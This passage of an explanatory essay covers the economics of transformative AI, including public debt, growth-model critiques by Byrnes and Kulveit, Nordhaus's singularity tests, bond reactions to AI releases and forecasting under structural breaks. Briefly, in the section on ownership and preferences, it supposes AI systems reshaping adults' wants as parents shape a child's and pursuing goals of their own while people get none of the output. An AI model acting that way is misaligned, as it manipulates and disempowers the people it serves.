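An economist with a stable-growth model would start from the first row and might work out how a tax rise would reduce the debt, without questioning whether growth will stay at 2%. Someone who expects explosive growth would go straight to the second row and conclude that the debt hardly matters. That conclusion assumes the government can still borrow at 2%, but investors who could earn 20% from machines would have little reason to lend at that rate.

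The third row is more realistic than the fourth, because governments don't refinance all their debt at once. It assumes that a tenth of the old debt falls due each year and that the government refinances it at 21%. The ratio halves, but only because the old lenders are locked into a low rate. A pension fund that lent 100 for ten years at 2% would get back 122, by which time the economy would be six times as large. A government with mostly short-term debt would be closer to the fourth row.

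Both approaches can also leave out tax revenue. If a government mainly taxes wages, and labour's share of income falls, its revenue will grow more slowly than output. Baumol's cost disease could make public services such as nursing and elderly care more expensive. The last column shows how much even a modest gap between taxes and spending would add to government debt.

More than twenty years ago, the economist Arnold Kling discussed the hope that AI would pay off the US debt, according to the Foundation for American Innovation's *Kurzweilomics Revisited* (2026). Kling thought the United States would easily pay off its debts if output per person rose more than fivefold by 2025, but it has less than doubled.

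Ray Kurzweil, the inventor whose forecasts Kling was discussing, blames the statistics. He estimates that American internet users get more than $1 trillion of value a year from social media, while the advertising that pays for it adds only $36 billion to GDP. Even if he is right, the unmeasured value doesn't help with the debt, because a government can't tax enjoyment that nobody pays for. The Foundation for American Innovation points out that AI has to produce taxable sales before it can fix public finances.

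### Is AI capital or labour?

Steven Byrnes, who works on AI safety, argues in *Four ways learning econ makes people dumber re future AI* (Byrnes, 2025) that an economics education can make people worse at reasoning about advanced AI. His first example is the words "labour" and "capital". He uses "AGI" to mean a bundle of chips, software, electricity and robots that can do what ambitious adults do, such as starting a company or learning a new trade. Economists tend to classify this as capital because it isn't human, but ordinary capital, such as a tractor, can't decide to leave farming and start a haulage firm.

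Jan Kulveit makes a similar point in *Post AGI economics as if nothing ever happens*. People could manufacture AI systems as they do capital, but the systems might also learn like workers and invent like researchers. They might belong to people or to themselves. An economics professor who commented on Byrnes's post would instead divide inputs into those that do physical work and those that process information, which would put a brain and a data centre in the same category.

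Calling machines workers doesn't necessarily change a model's results. In Korinek and Suh's model, machines eventually replace people perfectly, and the wage would collapse in the same way under either label. The label matters more for statistics. A commenter on Byrnes's *Applying traditional economic thinking to AGI* (2025) imagines an economy with 100 AI workers for every person. If the official figures counted both, unemployment could be 1% with every human out of work.

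### Would AI workers be expensive or cheap?

In the same post, Byrnes describes three beliefs that he thinks economists can't hold together:

- When the number of workers grows, people find new uses for them, so labour stays valuable.
- When demand for a manufactured product grows, factories make more of it and learn to make it cheaply.
- The world economy can't keep growing by far more than 100% a year.

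AGI would be both a worker and a manufactured product. The first belief implies that the chips and robots it runs on will stay expensive, while the second implies that they will become cheap. Companies can make large profits by building more of them if they are expensive, and AI entrepreneurs can do so by finding new uses for them if they are cheap. The economy expands either way, and Byrnes thinks the only consistent conclusion is explosive growth, which contradicts the third belief.

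One commenter replied that whether something is "expensive" or "cheap" depends on what its cost is compared with. An AI worker could cost little compared with the whole economy and still cost as much as its work is worth. This happens in Erdil and Besiroglu's calculation, where each AI worker costs what it takes to build one and the work stays valuable because the rest of the economy grows too. So the first two beliefs are compatible.

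In that calculation, the economy grew by 30% a year when an AI worker cost $15,000, but by only 6% at $150,000. Byrnes's first two principles imply that the economy will keep expanding, but not how fast, unless costs keep falling a long way. He guesses that an AI worker would cost well under $0.10 an hour at today's prices. Erdil and Besiroglu's $15,000 comes to about $0.57 an hour if the chips run day and night for three years. If Byrnes is right, growth could be much faster than 30%, but that conclusion depends on an estimate of how much computing a mind needs.

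Economists also use comparative advantage to argue that people will still have work. *What will remain for people to do* explains that machines may still leave some tasks to people, even if machines are better at all of them, because the machines may be more useful elsewhere. Kulveit replies that this depends on machines being scarce. A busy surgeon hires a secretary because typing takes time away from surgery, but a busy AI system could start another copy of itself to do the typing, using only the computing power the copy needs. People might still have a comparative advantage in something, but Kulveit imagines it paying a ten-thousandth of the minimum wage. At the US federal minimum of $7.25, that is less than a tenth of a cent an hour, too little for anyone to bother hiring.

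### What if AI changes who owns things and what people want?

Most growth models assume secure property rights. Kulveit observes that ownership is often just a database entry, which matters only while a state is able and willing to enforce it. Forecasting who will own the wealth of an automated economy therefore also involves forecasting who will hold power.

Economists usually take people's wants as given, too, and judge a policy by how well it satisfies them. Kulveit compares people living with much more capable AI to a five-year-old living with her parents. Parents can change what a child wants by threatening her, explaining consequences or showing her something new, and the law protects children from some of this influence. If AI systems could change adults' wants as easily, the claim that an economy gives people what they want would mean much less. He notes that some economists study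 how families shape preferences, but this work rarely reaches models of AI and growth.

The systems might also have goals of their own. If they owned capital and spent money on those goals, their spending would arguably count as consumption, and output could rise sharply while people got none of it.

A sceptical commenter asked which conclusions fail once a model allows for this. He wrote that forecasts of explosive GDP growth or a shrinking labour share seem to hold anyway. Kulveit replied with two examples: Acemoglu's estimate of AI's effect on productivity, and Trammell and Patel's essay on inequality. He put the chance that their central assumptions hold at about 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100, respectively, but gave little argument for those figures in his reply.

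The answer to the commenter's question differs by model. Trammell and Patel's prediction of extreme inequality depends on today's form of ownership lasting, so confiscation or self-owning AI would overturn it. The wage collapse in Korinek and Suh's model requires only that someone keep building machines that can do everything, whether those machines belong to shareholders, a government or themselves. Kulveit's argument is strongest on welfare, since higher output makes people better off only if they have some claim on it.

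He also warns more generally that if an analysis depends on ten separate assumptions, each with a 60% chance of being right, the chance that all ten are right is only 0.6%. This figure applies only when the conclusion needs every assumption and the assumptions are independent. A conclusion that needs only two of them would have a 36% chance of holding.

### Are economists ignoring this?

In the comments, several economists agreed with Byrnes and Kulveit. One thought his colleagues were worse than randomly chosen people at grasping what AGI could do. Another said that journal reviewers dislike unfamiliar assumptions, which makes papers on transformative AI very hard to publish.

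Others called Byrnes uncharitable. They argued that economics already has concepts that fit AI better than plain "capital", so his complaint was about certain economists. They also said that most academics outside economics doubt that superintelligence will arrive within about ten years. Byrnes conceded that he might have overdone the sarcasm, but didn't accept that timing explains the disagreement. He wrote that people plan for the climate of 2050 and 2100, and that anyone who expected superintelligence within fifty years would treat it as a central fact about the future.

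Economists' views have also changed. *What will remain for people to do* quotes a group of eminent researchers who wrote in 2017 that "history books are usually a safer guide to the future" than science fiction. In July 2026, economists and AI researchers, including sixteen Nobel laureates, signed a statement calling for urgent preparation for AI that could reshape the economy at unprecedented speed (Stanford Digital Economy Lab, 2026). But Kulveit objects mostly to economists' models, and rebuilding those is much harder than signing a statement.

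### What economists find missing in explosion scenarios

Robin Hanson made some of the best-known objections in 2008, when he and Yudkowsky debated AI on the blog *Overcoming Bias*. Hanson thinks world output could one day double every two weeks, but he doubted that one project could get far ahead of everyone else. In his view, better AI would come from many improvements made by many groups. These groups would trade with and copy each other, so growth would spread through a whole economy, as it did with farming and industry.

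Hanson also objected to the method. Economists had tested their concepts against data on firms and countries, but nobody had done the same for "recursive self-improvement", and he wanted to see such ideas work on familiar cases first. Yudkowsky replied that all those data came from a world where human brains stayed the same. He argued that a machine that redesigns its own way of thinking removes that constant, so success on the old cases would prove little.

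Yudkowsky's reply is a good reason to distrust the old models, but it isn't evidence for a new one. Events so far fit Hanson's view better than Yudkowsky's on whether one project will pull ahead. Chan and colleagues report that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all use AI for much of their programming. However, Yudkowsky would expect a gap to open when a company fully automates its research, and none of the three has done so. Whether one project pulls ahead matters for policy as well as growth, because a single runaway project raises the question of who controls it, while a crowded field raises more familiar questions about competition and who gets the profits.

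People disagree about what limits technological progress. Some think the main limit is the thinking ability of individual minds, so machines that think better would remove it. Others see human thinking as one of many tools, including engines, mines and laboratories, any of which can hold progress back. They point out that human brains haven't grown in 20,000 years, while technology has changed enormously. But there are now about two thousand times as many brains as there were 12,000 years ago, and Kremer's evidence suggests that this helped. The task models quantify this disagreement. With σ at 0.5, unlimited cognitive work raised output by 50 to 125%, depending on how easily people could change jobs.

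Economists also ask who would buy everything. Under Byrnes's second post, one commenter argued that people consume things for their own sake and that AI systems might not. Byrnes replied that an economy can run on ambitious projects as well as on films and cars. He wrote that Jeff Bezos spends $2 billion a year on his rocket company, and that AI systems could work towards curing cancer or building quantum computers. The commenter answered that this works for people who spend their own money and expect nothing back, but that lenders would panic if every large company suddenly put all its funds into rockets.

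Byrnes regards much of this as bookkeeping. Statisticians would presumably count food for slaves as a cost of production, like fuel for a tractor, but count the same food as consumption once the slaves were free. GDP would jump even though nobody had grown more wheat. This is a fair point about GDP, but it doesn't answer the question about lenders. Today's investors pay for chips because they expect customers to pay for what the chips do, and they will stop funding construction if those customers don't appear.

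Explosion forecasts also tend to leave out how better technology leads to higher output. In 2001, Kurzweil expected annual growth of more than 3.5% in the United States. The Foundation for American Innovation found that between 2002 and 2024, growth exceeded that rate only in 2004, during a housing boom, and in 2021, during the recovery from the pandemic, even though computers improved enormously over the period. The foundation adds that better entertainment could even lower output, and cites a study in which improved video games led young men to work less. The growth record is strong evidence against predicting growth directly from gains in computing power, but weaker evidence about AI that can do most jobs, which didn't exist in those years.

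Byrnes says that GDP is a poor measure of technological change, because a cheap new technology adds little to GDP if regulation keeps everything else expensive. Trammell, interviewed in Epoch AI's *Economics of AI*, also warns that real GDP "is not a quantity", since new goods change what wealth means. Both points can be used to defend explosion scenarios against the objection that GDP growth has been ordinary. But anyone who relies on them can't also promise that AI will raise GDP enough to pay off the public debt.

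### An agenda that combines both

*A Research Agenda for the Economics of Transformative AI* (Brynjolfsson, Korinek and Agrawal, 2025) sets out nine "Grand Challenges" for economists. According to Wladawsky-Berger (2025), it defines transformative AI as AI that raises TFP growth to at least three to five times its historical average. In the Solow example, income per person would then grow by 6 to 10% a year, far faster than any leading economy has sustained but well below the 30% of explosive growth.

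The agenda contains 21 questions, which the blogger himaginary (2025), in *転換的なAIの経済学のための研究計画*, lists in full. The table paraphrases some of them.

| Challenge | What the agenda asks |
|---|---|
| Economic growth | What will be the main bottlenecks? How scarce will labour, capital and computing power be? |
| Innovation | Which fields will AI affect most? |
| Income distribution | Will inequality rise or fall? What will happen to wages and social safety nets? |
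| Decision-making power | What are the risks if a few companies or countries gain most of the economic power? |
| Geoeconomics | How could AI change trade, security and global governance? |
| Information | What will make truth or misinformation spread? |
| Safety | How can society balance economic benefits against catastrophic risks? |
| Well-being | How will people keep a sense of worth if nobody needs their work? |
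| Transition | How can societies prepare for sudden mass unemployment or conflict? |

Existing growth models can address much of the first three rows. The questions about power and catastrophic risk come from the explosion literature, but here economists ask them alongside questions about wages and safety nets. The questions in the transition row most require combining the two approaches, because the cost of adjusting depends on both how fast AI improves and how fast firms and workers can respond.

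The 21 questions on the list don't cover whether AI systems might own property or count as consumers, and they don't mention public debt or interest rates. Wladawsky-Berger summarizes the questions in different words and includes one that is missing from himaginary's list, about how economists could detect the early signs of a growth explosion driven by AI.

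## What evidence would show that growth is leaving its old path?

The best-known attempt to detect a growth explosion early is *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (Nordhaus, 2015). William Nordhaus, an economist at Yale, chose several statistics that should change as an explosion approaches and checked them in American data. He defines a singularity as growth above 20% a year, somewhat below the 30% that defines explosive growth.

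His model is close to Solow's, except that capital consists of computers and software, and labour stands for every other input. Growth rises without limit if the elasticity of substitution (σ) between capital and labour is above 1. In his example, σ is 1.25, computers improve by 10% a year and the number of workers is constant. After about 70 years, growth is too high to fit on his chart.

### Nordhaus's tests

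The results below come from a revision dated January 2017.

| What he measured | What an approaching explosion would do to it | What he found |
|---|---|---|
| σ between capital and labour | It has to be above 1 | Around 1, too close to call |
| TFP growth | Push it up | It peaked in the 1950s and was 1.0% a year from 2000 to 2014 |
| Capital's share of income | Push it towards 100% | Rising by almost 0.5 points a year since 2000 |
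| Capital relative to output | Make it rise ever faster | Falling slowly since 1960, then nearly flat |
| Computers, software and similar assets as a share of all capital | Push it towards 100% | Rising, though the share of computers themselves had begun to fall |
| TFP growth outside the computer industry | Push it up, if computers improve faster than the statistics record | No broad rise |

He also looked at whether consumers were spending a rising share of their money on whatever was getting cheaper fastest, which could speed up growth. Across 89 categories of American spending since 1929, spending shifted slightly away from those products, which slowed growth by about 0.1 percentage points a year.

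Nordhaus extended the trends from the two tests, of six in the table, that gave a positive result. In his simulation, growth passes 20% when capital receives about 80% of income. Capital's share would reach that level around 2100, give or take 20 years, and the other trend would take more than a century. The 2015 version had already concluded that the singularity "is not near". A commenter on *Are we approaching the singularity?* counted seven tests in the 2021 version, of which two pointed to a singularity more than a hundred years away and five failed.

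Newer figures for capital's share don't change the assessment much. Jones and Tonetti estimate that capital's share of income in American private business rose from 33% in 2000 to 42% in 2023. At that pace it would reach 80% around 2120. Most of the rise came before AI could have contributed much, and Nordhaus warned that housing and measurement errors might explain much of the earlier increase.

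Falling equipment prices alone aren't evidence that growth is leaving its old path. Computers have become far cheaper, but businesses now spend a smaller share of their income on them than they did in the late 1990s.

Nordhaus's tests can miss some growth explosions because he designed them to detect the kind that requires σ to be above 1. In the task models, σ is below 1 and growth can still explode once machines take over the last tasks. In one of Jones and Tonetti's simulations, growth accelerates for decades while capital's share stays near 36%, so an economist who watched only that share would miss the acceleration. TFP growth is a better indicator because it should rise whichever model is right, but Nordhaus points out that it can also rise for reasons unrelated to AI.

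### Building AI and using it

A construction boom can raise growth for a while even if the economy is still on its old path. A data centre counts towards GDP as it is built, whether or not anyone later uses it. If spending on data centres rises from 1% to 2% of GDP within a year, it adds about one percentage point to growth, minus spending on imported chips. If spending then stays at 2% of GDP, the boost disappears the following year. To keep adding a point, spending would have to rise by another 1% of GDP every year.

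The gains from using AI should appear in TFP instead, especially in industries that buy AI rather than sell it. There is little evidence of this so far. Nine out of ten executives in the survey described earlier reported no effect on productivity, and programmers who wrote far more code with AI didn't get more downloads of their software. Most of AI's visible contribution to growth has probably come from construction.

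Investment shows what companies expect. Wachter and Wachter (2026) combine technology companies' spending with industry forecasts to infer how much growth would accompany that spending. They estimate a total of 5 to 58 percentage points of additional GDP growth by 2030, a very wide range, and expected long-term growth of about 7% a year. The method can't show whether the companies are right or have overbuilt.

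### Would interest rates give a warning?

People who expect to be much richer in ten years have less reason to save now, and so do people who expect to be dead. With fewer willing lenders, borrowers have to offer more interest. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023), in *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing*, therefore suggest watching long-term real interest rates for signs that investors expect transformative AI. The standard formula is

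i = ρ + γg

where i is the real interest rate and g is the growth of consumption per person. People's impatience is ρ, which includes any yearly risk of death. The last parameter, γ, describes how quickly extra money loses its value as people get richer. If γ is 1, a person who consumes twice as much gets half as much benefit from another dollar.

With ρ at 1% and γ at 1, growth of 1% gives an interest rate of 2%, roughly normal for a rich country, and growth of 30% gives 31%. Economists usually put γ between 0.5 and 5, so growth of 30% would imply a rate of at least 16%.

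When Chow and colleagues first published the argument in 2023, real interest rates on 30- to 50-year loans were low. They concluded that either transformative AI was unlikely within that time or investors were badly underestimating it.

That conclusion is right if the alternative is that investors are sure AI is coming, but it's much weaker if the alternative is that they only think it quite possible. The next table uses the same values of ρ and γ, and assumes that consumption normally grows by 1% a year but might start growing by 30% a year in 20 years.

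| Chance that growth jumps to 30% after 20 years | Real interest rate on a 30-year loan |
|---|---|
| 0% | 2.0% |
| 10% | 2.3% |
| 25% | 2.9% |
| 50% | 4.1% |
| 100% | 11.7% |

A 10% chance of explosive growth within 30 years adds only a third of a percentage point to the annual interest rate on a 30-year loan. Money repaid when everybody is already rich is worth almost nothing to a lender, so a 10% chance of that future lowers the loan's value today by about 10%. The lender needs a higher rate to make up for that loss, but the increase is small because it is spread over 30 years. A 10% chance of extinction within the 30 years would have about the same effect.

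Other forces easily hide a change that small. *What Next for r\*?* (Rachel, 2025) attributes a fall of about 5 percentage points in rich countries' underlying real interest rate to half a century of shifts in saving and investment. *Does AI Raise or Lower Neutral Rates?*, from the investment company PIMCO, reports that one measure of expected real rates has risen by about a percentage point since January 2023. AI could be part of the reason, but the rise alone can't show that. In the Mercatus Center's *Basil Halperin on Macroeconomic Policy in an Age of Transformative AI* (March 2026), Halperin explains why Silicon Valley's growth expectations still hadn't shown up in interest rates.

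The link between growth and interest rates is disputed. Using inflation-linked bonds and ten-year forecasts from 89 countries, Chow and colleagues find that real rates are higher when people expect more growth. Several earlier studies found a weak or even negative link. Chow and colleagues think those studies often relied on short-term rates, which can be high when growth is low because a central bank that raises rates slows the economy.

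They also discuss cases in which rates wouldn't respond:

- **Uncertainty.** If AI might make people either much richer or poorer, they may save more as a precaution. With γ at 2, uncertainty of about 10 percentage points either way in yearly growth lowers the interest rate by 2 points.
- **Comparison with others.** If people care only about being richer than their neighbours, growth that lifts everyone equally gives them no reason to save less.
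- **New goods.** If AI keeps inventing things that people badly want, an extra dollar may stay valuable however rich they become. Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) raises a related objection, that economic growth "is not really one thing".

Even if the theory is right, investors may not act on it. Some may never have thought seriously about explosive growth. A few well-informed investors could try to correct the price by borrowing long-term bonds and selling them, hoping to buy them back for less. If the interest rate on a 30-year loan rose from 2% to 3%, a bond that makes a single payment after 30 years would lose about a quarter of its value, and they would make a large profit. But they would have to keep borrowing bonds until other investors came to agree with them, which could take many years, and lenders might demand repayment before then. Investors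 who expected everyone to be dead or extremely rich would also have less reason to make the bet, because they would have little use for the profit.

### How bond prices react to new AI models

Another approach is to look at how investors respond to news about AI. In *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?*, Andrews and Farboodi (2025) studied US government bonds around major releases by Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. The July 2026 version covers 30 release dates between November 2022 and December 2025.

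Bond yields (the interest a buyer earns) fell after the releases, by more than 0.1 percentage points on average for some bonds, and were still lower six weeks later. Yields on inflation-linked bonds followed the same pattern. If investors had taken the releases as signs of faster growth, yields should have risen.

To see whether this could be chance, Andrews and Farboodi repeated the calculation 5,000 times with random dates from the same years. Over 15 trading days either side of a release, the falls were larger than nearly all those around random dates, even after a correction for testing many bonds at once. Over 30 days either side, the corrected result was no longer statistically significant.

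They then sorted the releases using Metaculus, a public forecasting website. Around 17 releases, forecasters moved their median date for general AI earlier, and yields fell clearly. Around the other 13, forecasters moved it later, and yields hardly changed. So investors seem to react to something about AI progress.

It's harder to say what investors are reacting to. In the simplest version of the theory, the average release lowered expected consumption growth by about 0.05 percentage points a year. Thirty such releases would lower it by 1.5 points, which is most of the growth that Americans are used to. Alternatively, each release lowered the yearly chance of an extreme outcome by about 0.1 percentage points. Extinction and limitless abundance both count, since they have the same effect on bond prices because money is useless in both (Andrews and Farboodi 2025, *Pricing Transformative AI*,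 earlier version). For thirty releases to do this, investors would have had to start with a yearly chance of about 3% or more. Both explanations are hard to believe if the effects add up across releases.

Faster growth might also lower the interest rate on safe bonds. Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026) quotes the abstract of a model in which growth rises from 2% to 11% while the safe interest rate falls to near zero. Andrews and Farboodi explain that in such a model, AI shifts wealth towards people who own shares, while the people whose saving sets the price of safe bonds expect to consume less. They also mention that the gains may go to wealthy people who save most of them, or that AI may improve public finances and make government bonds safer. In Wachter and Wachter's model, by contrast, expected growth is 7% and the safe rate rises, but only by about half a percentage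 point.

Björkegren's *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (2025) finds that bond yields fall when a company releases a closed model and rise when it releases one that anyone can download. The overall effect of AI news on interest rates may therefore be smaller than the effect of closed releases alone.

The timing is also awkward, since yields start falling 10 to 15 trading days before the average release. Andrews and Farboodi suggest that early testers may have spread the news. Their result holds up reasonably well when they leave out individual releases or control for other economic news, and it still held when the original 15 dates were doubled. It is decent evidence that investors pay attention to AI, but it can't show whether they expect faster growth, because economists disagree about whether that expectation should raise or lower yields.

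### Why the evidence may come late

In Jones and Tonetti's slower simulation, futures that end in explosion and in near-stagnation look the same for about 75 years. The acceleration they share would also be hard to detect. Suppose that growth in a typical year is 2 percentage points above or below its average, and that each year's deviation is independent of the last. To be reasonably confident that average growth had risen from 2% to 2.5%, economists would need about 64 years of data. A rise to 3% would take 16 years to confirm, while a rise to 10% would be obvious almost immediately. Economists relying on ordinary growth statistics would thus have little warning of a slow acceleration and would mostly confirm a fast one after it had started.

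New technologies can also make productivity look worse before it looks better, a pattern economists call the productivity J-curve. Suppose a firm has 100 workers who each make one unit of output, and it moves five of them to redesigning its work around AI. Measured output falls to 95 because the statistics mostly don't count a better way of working as an investment, even though it is valuable. When the five return, the new methods let the 100 workers make 110 units. Productivity then jumps, but the statistics leave out the earlier work that made the jump possible.

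Weak productivity figures in the first years of AI are therefore equally compatible with a later boom and with AI being a disappointment, so the J-curve isn't a reason to discount them indefinitely. If the J-curve explanation is right, firms that reorganised early will pull ahead of similar firms that didn't, and researchers can check this long before national figures change.

### Could growth be speeding up unnoticed?

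Nordhaus quotes Hal Varian, then Google's chief economist, who claimed in 2015 that productivity was exploding in Silicon Valley but that nobody had a good way to measure it. Statisticians do struggle to measure new goods and rapidly falling prices. If consumers spent 1% of their money on AI services, and that money bought ten times as much each year as the year before, statisticians who recorded no improvement would miss about 2.3 percentage points of growth a year (1% times the natural logarithm of 10).

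The error would be far less serious for AI sold to other businesses. If a bank buys AI that is better than the statistics suggest, the bank produces more than its recorded inputs can explain, and the difference appears as TFP growth in banking. Nordhaus used this effect in the last test in his table. He accepted that official figures understated growth in some products, such as mobile phones, but found no general rise in TFP outside the computer industry up to 2014.

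Jones and Trammell propose avoiding the problem by using the statistical value of a life, which economists infer from what people will pay to avoid small risks. If 10,000 workers each demand an extra $1,000 a year to take a job with a 1 in 10,000 yearly risk of death, they receive $10 million in total for one expected death, so the value of a life is $10 million. The better life is, the more people should be willing to pay to keep living, whether the improvement comes from higher wages, a free app or a new product. If AI made life much better while measured incomes hardly moved, the value of a life should rise relative to income.

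This measure expresses the value of life in dollars, so it also depends on how useful an extra dollar is to people. If new goods made life 50% better and also made each extra dollar 50% more useful, the figure wouldn't change. It would also miss growth that never reaches people, such as robots building more robots, which GDP would count as investment.

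## How can economists reason when past relationships may stop holding?

The evidence so far can't show whether growth is about to depart from its past trend. Economists therefore have to forecast with relationships they estimated from past data, such as how much people save or how far research raises productivity, without knowing whether these will last. A lasting change in such relationships is called a structural break. Economists have long dealt with breaks caused by wars, policy changes and financial crises, and some of what they learned applies to AI.

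### The Lucas critique

In the 1970s, economists compared policies using large statistical models. They estimated equations for spending, investment and wages from past data, then used them to calculate the effects of a new policy. In *Econometric Policy Evaluation* (1976), Robert Lucas objected that this method assumes people will keep making decisions in the same way. People look ahead when they decide, so a policy that changes what they expect also changes the equations.

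Consumer spending was one of his examples. Suppose people spend 90% of any extra income they expect to last and save all of any they think is temporary. If half of the variation in income is temporary, an economist will find that people spend 45 cents of each extra dollar. Now suppose AI brings raises that everybody expects to keep. People will spend 90 cents of each extra dollar, twice the estimate, although they are following the same rule. The fixed saving rate in Solow's model has the same weakness, since expectations affect saving too.

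Lucas accepted that the statistical models forecast well over short periods. If a model's recent forecasts had been too high, forecasters lowered the next ones by the average error, which let them keep up with gradual change. He argued that this success was no evidence that the models could predict the effects of a new policy. He also noted that new technology can change relationships directly, by altering how inputs turn into output. AI could change both technology and expectations.

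### What happens when an average shifts

In *An Overview of Forecasting Facing Breaks*, Castle, Clements and Hendry (2016) show that a model can leave out an important factor and still forecast correctly on average, as long as that factor keeps its usual average. If the strength of a relationship changes but the averages don't, forecasts become less precise without being consistently too high or too low. They blame most large forecast failures on shifts in the averages.

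Suppose growth has averaged 2% for decades and, after any disturbance, closes half the gap to that average each year. An economist uses this rule to forecast growth one year ahead. Then the average rises to 6%, and growth starts closing half the gap to 6% instead.

| Year after the shift | Actual growth | Forecast from the old rule | The same, plus last year's error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.0% | 2.0% | 2.0% |
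| 2 | 5.0% | 3.0% | 5.0% |
| 3 | 5.5% | 3.5% | 5.5% |
| 4 | 5.75% | 3.75% | 5.75% |

The old rule's forecast is 2 points too low every year because it always predicts that growth will fall back towards 2%. Adding last year's error to the forecast fixes this from the second year on. In ordinary times, though, last year's error is mostly chance, and adding it makes the typical error about 40% larger if errors are independent from year to year.

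The correction also does not improve long forecasts made before the shift. A ten-year forecast based on 2% growth would put total growth at 22%, but in this example the economy grows by 72%.

Castle and colleagues tested such corrections on British growth from 2008 to early 2011. A model based on past growth, inflation and interest rates overpredicted annual growth by 1.2 percentage points on average, and its typical error was 2.0 points. A correction almost eliminated the average error and cut the typical error to 1.1 points. For British unemployment between 2009 and 2014, a similar correction made the forecasts worse, raising the typical error from 0.9 to 1.1 points.

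Unemployment was easier to forecast because one useful relationship still held. After output fell by 6%, unemployment rose from 5.5% to 8%, much less than a model that linked it to output had predicted. A model that linked unemployment to the gap between real interest rates and growth did far better, and that relationship had held fairly steadily for 150 years. So when one relationship breaks, others can still be useful, though it's hard to know in advance which will last.

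Good forecasts and good explanations can also come from different models. Hendry and Mizon (2012) argue that sound policy advice requires understanding how the whole economy works, but accurate forecasting may not. Someone deciding how to prepare for AI needs that understanding, because a forecast correction that works one year ahead can't show what a new tax would do in an economy growing at 20%.

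Castle and colleagues think accurate forecasts of breaks will often be impossible. Where a forecast has some chance of succeeding, they suggest looking beyond ordinary economic data to possible causes of the break, such as new laws or wars. For a break caused by AI, the equivalent would be evidence on how much AI is speeding up its own development.

### Follow the path as well as the end point

Many growth models describe only where the economy settles, but two economies can reach the same place with very different amounts of hardship along the way. Suppose AI eliminates half the jobs in an occupation. If people work for 40 years and their ages are evenly spread, a fortieth of the original workforce retires each year. Over 20 years, the occupation can shrink by half without layoffs if employers don't replace retirees. If the same change takes five years, retirement covers only an eighth of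 the original jobs, and employers have to lay off another three eighths of the workforce.

A long-run model would treat these two cases as identical. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that adjustment costs may rise with the speed of change. They mention the China shock, the surge of Chinese imports that hit American manufacturing, as a case where some economists think this happened.

### Measure the feedback as it is now

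Cunningham and colleagues allow the strength of feedback in AI research to change. Their condition for self-sustaining acceleration applies at the current level of technology, so they recommend estimating the feedback's strength repeatedly and extrapolating when it might cross the threshold. They consider this arguably the most important measurement for judging whether such an acceleration will happen.

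The strength of the feedback can change in either direction. Suppose that an AI system depends on two processes that use equal amounts of computing power, and AI helps improve only one of them. At first, a 1% improvement in that process makes the whole system 0.5% more efficient. Once the process is nine times as efficient as the other, a further 1% improvement adds only 0.1%. An early estimate would then overstate the feedback fivefold. On the other hand, Cunningham and colleagues think the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 raised research productivity much more than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2.

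One part of their estimate becomes unreliable when progress accelerates. They calculate r by dividing the growth of technology by that of research effort, which works only on a balanced growth path. In general, Jones's equation implies that

growth of g = λ × (growth of research effort) − (1−φ) × g

where g is the growth rate of technology. When g is constant, the left side is zero and the ratio of the two growth rates equals r. When g is rising, the ratio is too low.

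For example, suppose λ is 1 and φ is 0, so the true r is 1, and technology and research effort both grow by 20% a year. Then companies start using AI for research, and research effort grows by 60% a year. Because technology takes time to respond, an economist who estimates r by dividing the growth rate of technology by that of research effort will get 0.33 just after the change, 0.48 a year later and 0.75 after three years. These low estimates would make the feedback look weak while it was speeding up progress.

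Economists could correct for this if they knew λ, but they can rarely estimate it separately from φ. Cunningham and colleagues think past progress was steady enough for the ratio to be a reasonable guide, but they don't expect this to last if AI speeds up research. In a METR note, two of the nine economists behind the paper call its current numbers "very loose" and a first draft. They also say they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

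### Find limits that don't depend on a growth model

Some limits follow from accounting. An economy can't invest more than it produces unless it borrows from abroad. American capital is worth about 2.9 years of output, so even if Americans invested everything they produced, they would add only about 34% to the capital stock in a year. After 5% of the old stock wore out, the increase would be just under 30%. At that rate, the stock would take 2.7 years to double.

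With today's machines, no saving rate could sustain growth of 30% a year. Anyone who forecasts such growth is also forecasting a much shorter doubling time for factories, chip plants and power stations. Engineers can estimate that time directly. If a robot factory takes two years to make everything needed for a second one, the number of factories can't double in less than two years, however good the software gets.

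Economists can also use accounting to infer quantities that nobody measures directly. If an AI company triples its research budget while the prices it pays fall by a quarter, it can buy four times as much research. The right price index is hard to find, since computing power gets cheaper quickly and salaries don't.

The shares of that budget set another limit. If a company divides its budget to get the most research for its money, each input's share of costs equals the elasticity of research effort with respect to that input. For example, if AI researchers account for 10% of the budget, 1% more of them adds 0.1% to research effort.

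This gives a check on the 15% threshold, which requires a one-point gain on the Epoch Capabilities Index to raise research effort by 15%. Estimates that Cunningham and colleagues cite imply that a one-point gain has about the same effect as adding 15 to 30% more AI researchers. The threshold would then be met only if running AI researchers took up at least half of the research budget at the higher estimate, or all of it at the lower one. If their share were only 10%, a one-point gain would raise research effort by just 1.5 to 3%.

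AI companies don't publish that share, and the estimates of what a one-point gain is worth are old and combine studies of different tasks. Companies may also misjudge how useful AI is, in which case their budgets reflect only what they believe. A published figure for that share would still narrow the range of plausible answers considerably.

### Say which assumption separates the scenarios

Scenarios labelled "slow" and "fast" are hard to learn from if they differ in several ways. The scenarios in the table below differ only in how much AI eventually raises output and how long the gain takes to arrive. In all of them, the economy would grow by 2% a year without AI.

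| Total gain from AI | Growth a year if the gain takes 10 years | Growth a year if it takes 40 years |
|---|---|---|
| Output rises by half | 6.2% | 3.0% |
| Output rises tenfold | 28% | 8.0% |

Two economists can forecast similar growth for the next decade, say 6% and 8%, for different reasons. The first may expect modest gains from a technology that firms adopt quickly, after which growth returns to 2%, while the second expects enormous gains that arrive slowly. Evidence on how quickly firms adopt the technology and how much it saves them would help economists choose between the forecasts. Simulations such as GATE allow the same kind of comparison with many more assumptions.

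### Ask for forecasts that depend on AI progress

Most forecasts of AI's economic effects combine a guess about how fast AI will improve with a guess about how that would affect the economy. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) separates these two guesses. Between October 2025 and February 2026, researchers at the Forecasting Research Institute and their co-authors surveyed 69 economists, 52 AI experts from companies and policy institutes, 38 superforecasters (people with a record of very accurate forecasts) and 401 members of the public.

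Participants considered three scenarios for what AI will be able to do by 2030:

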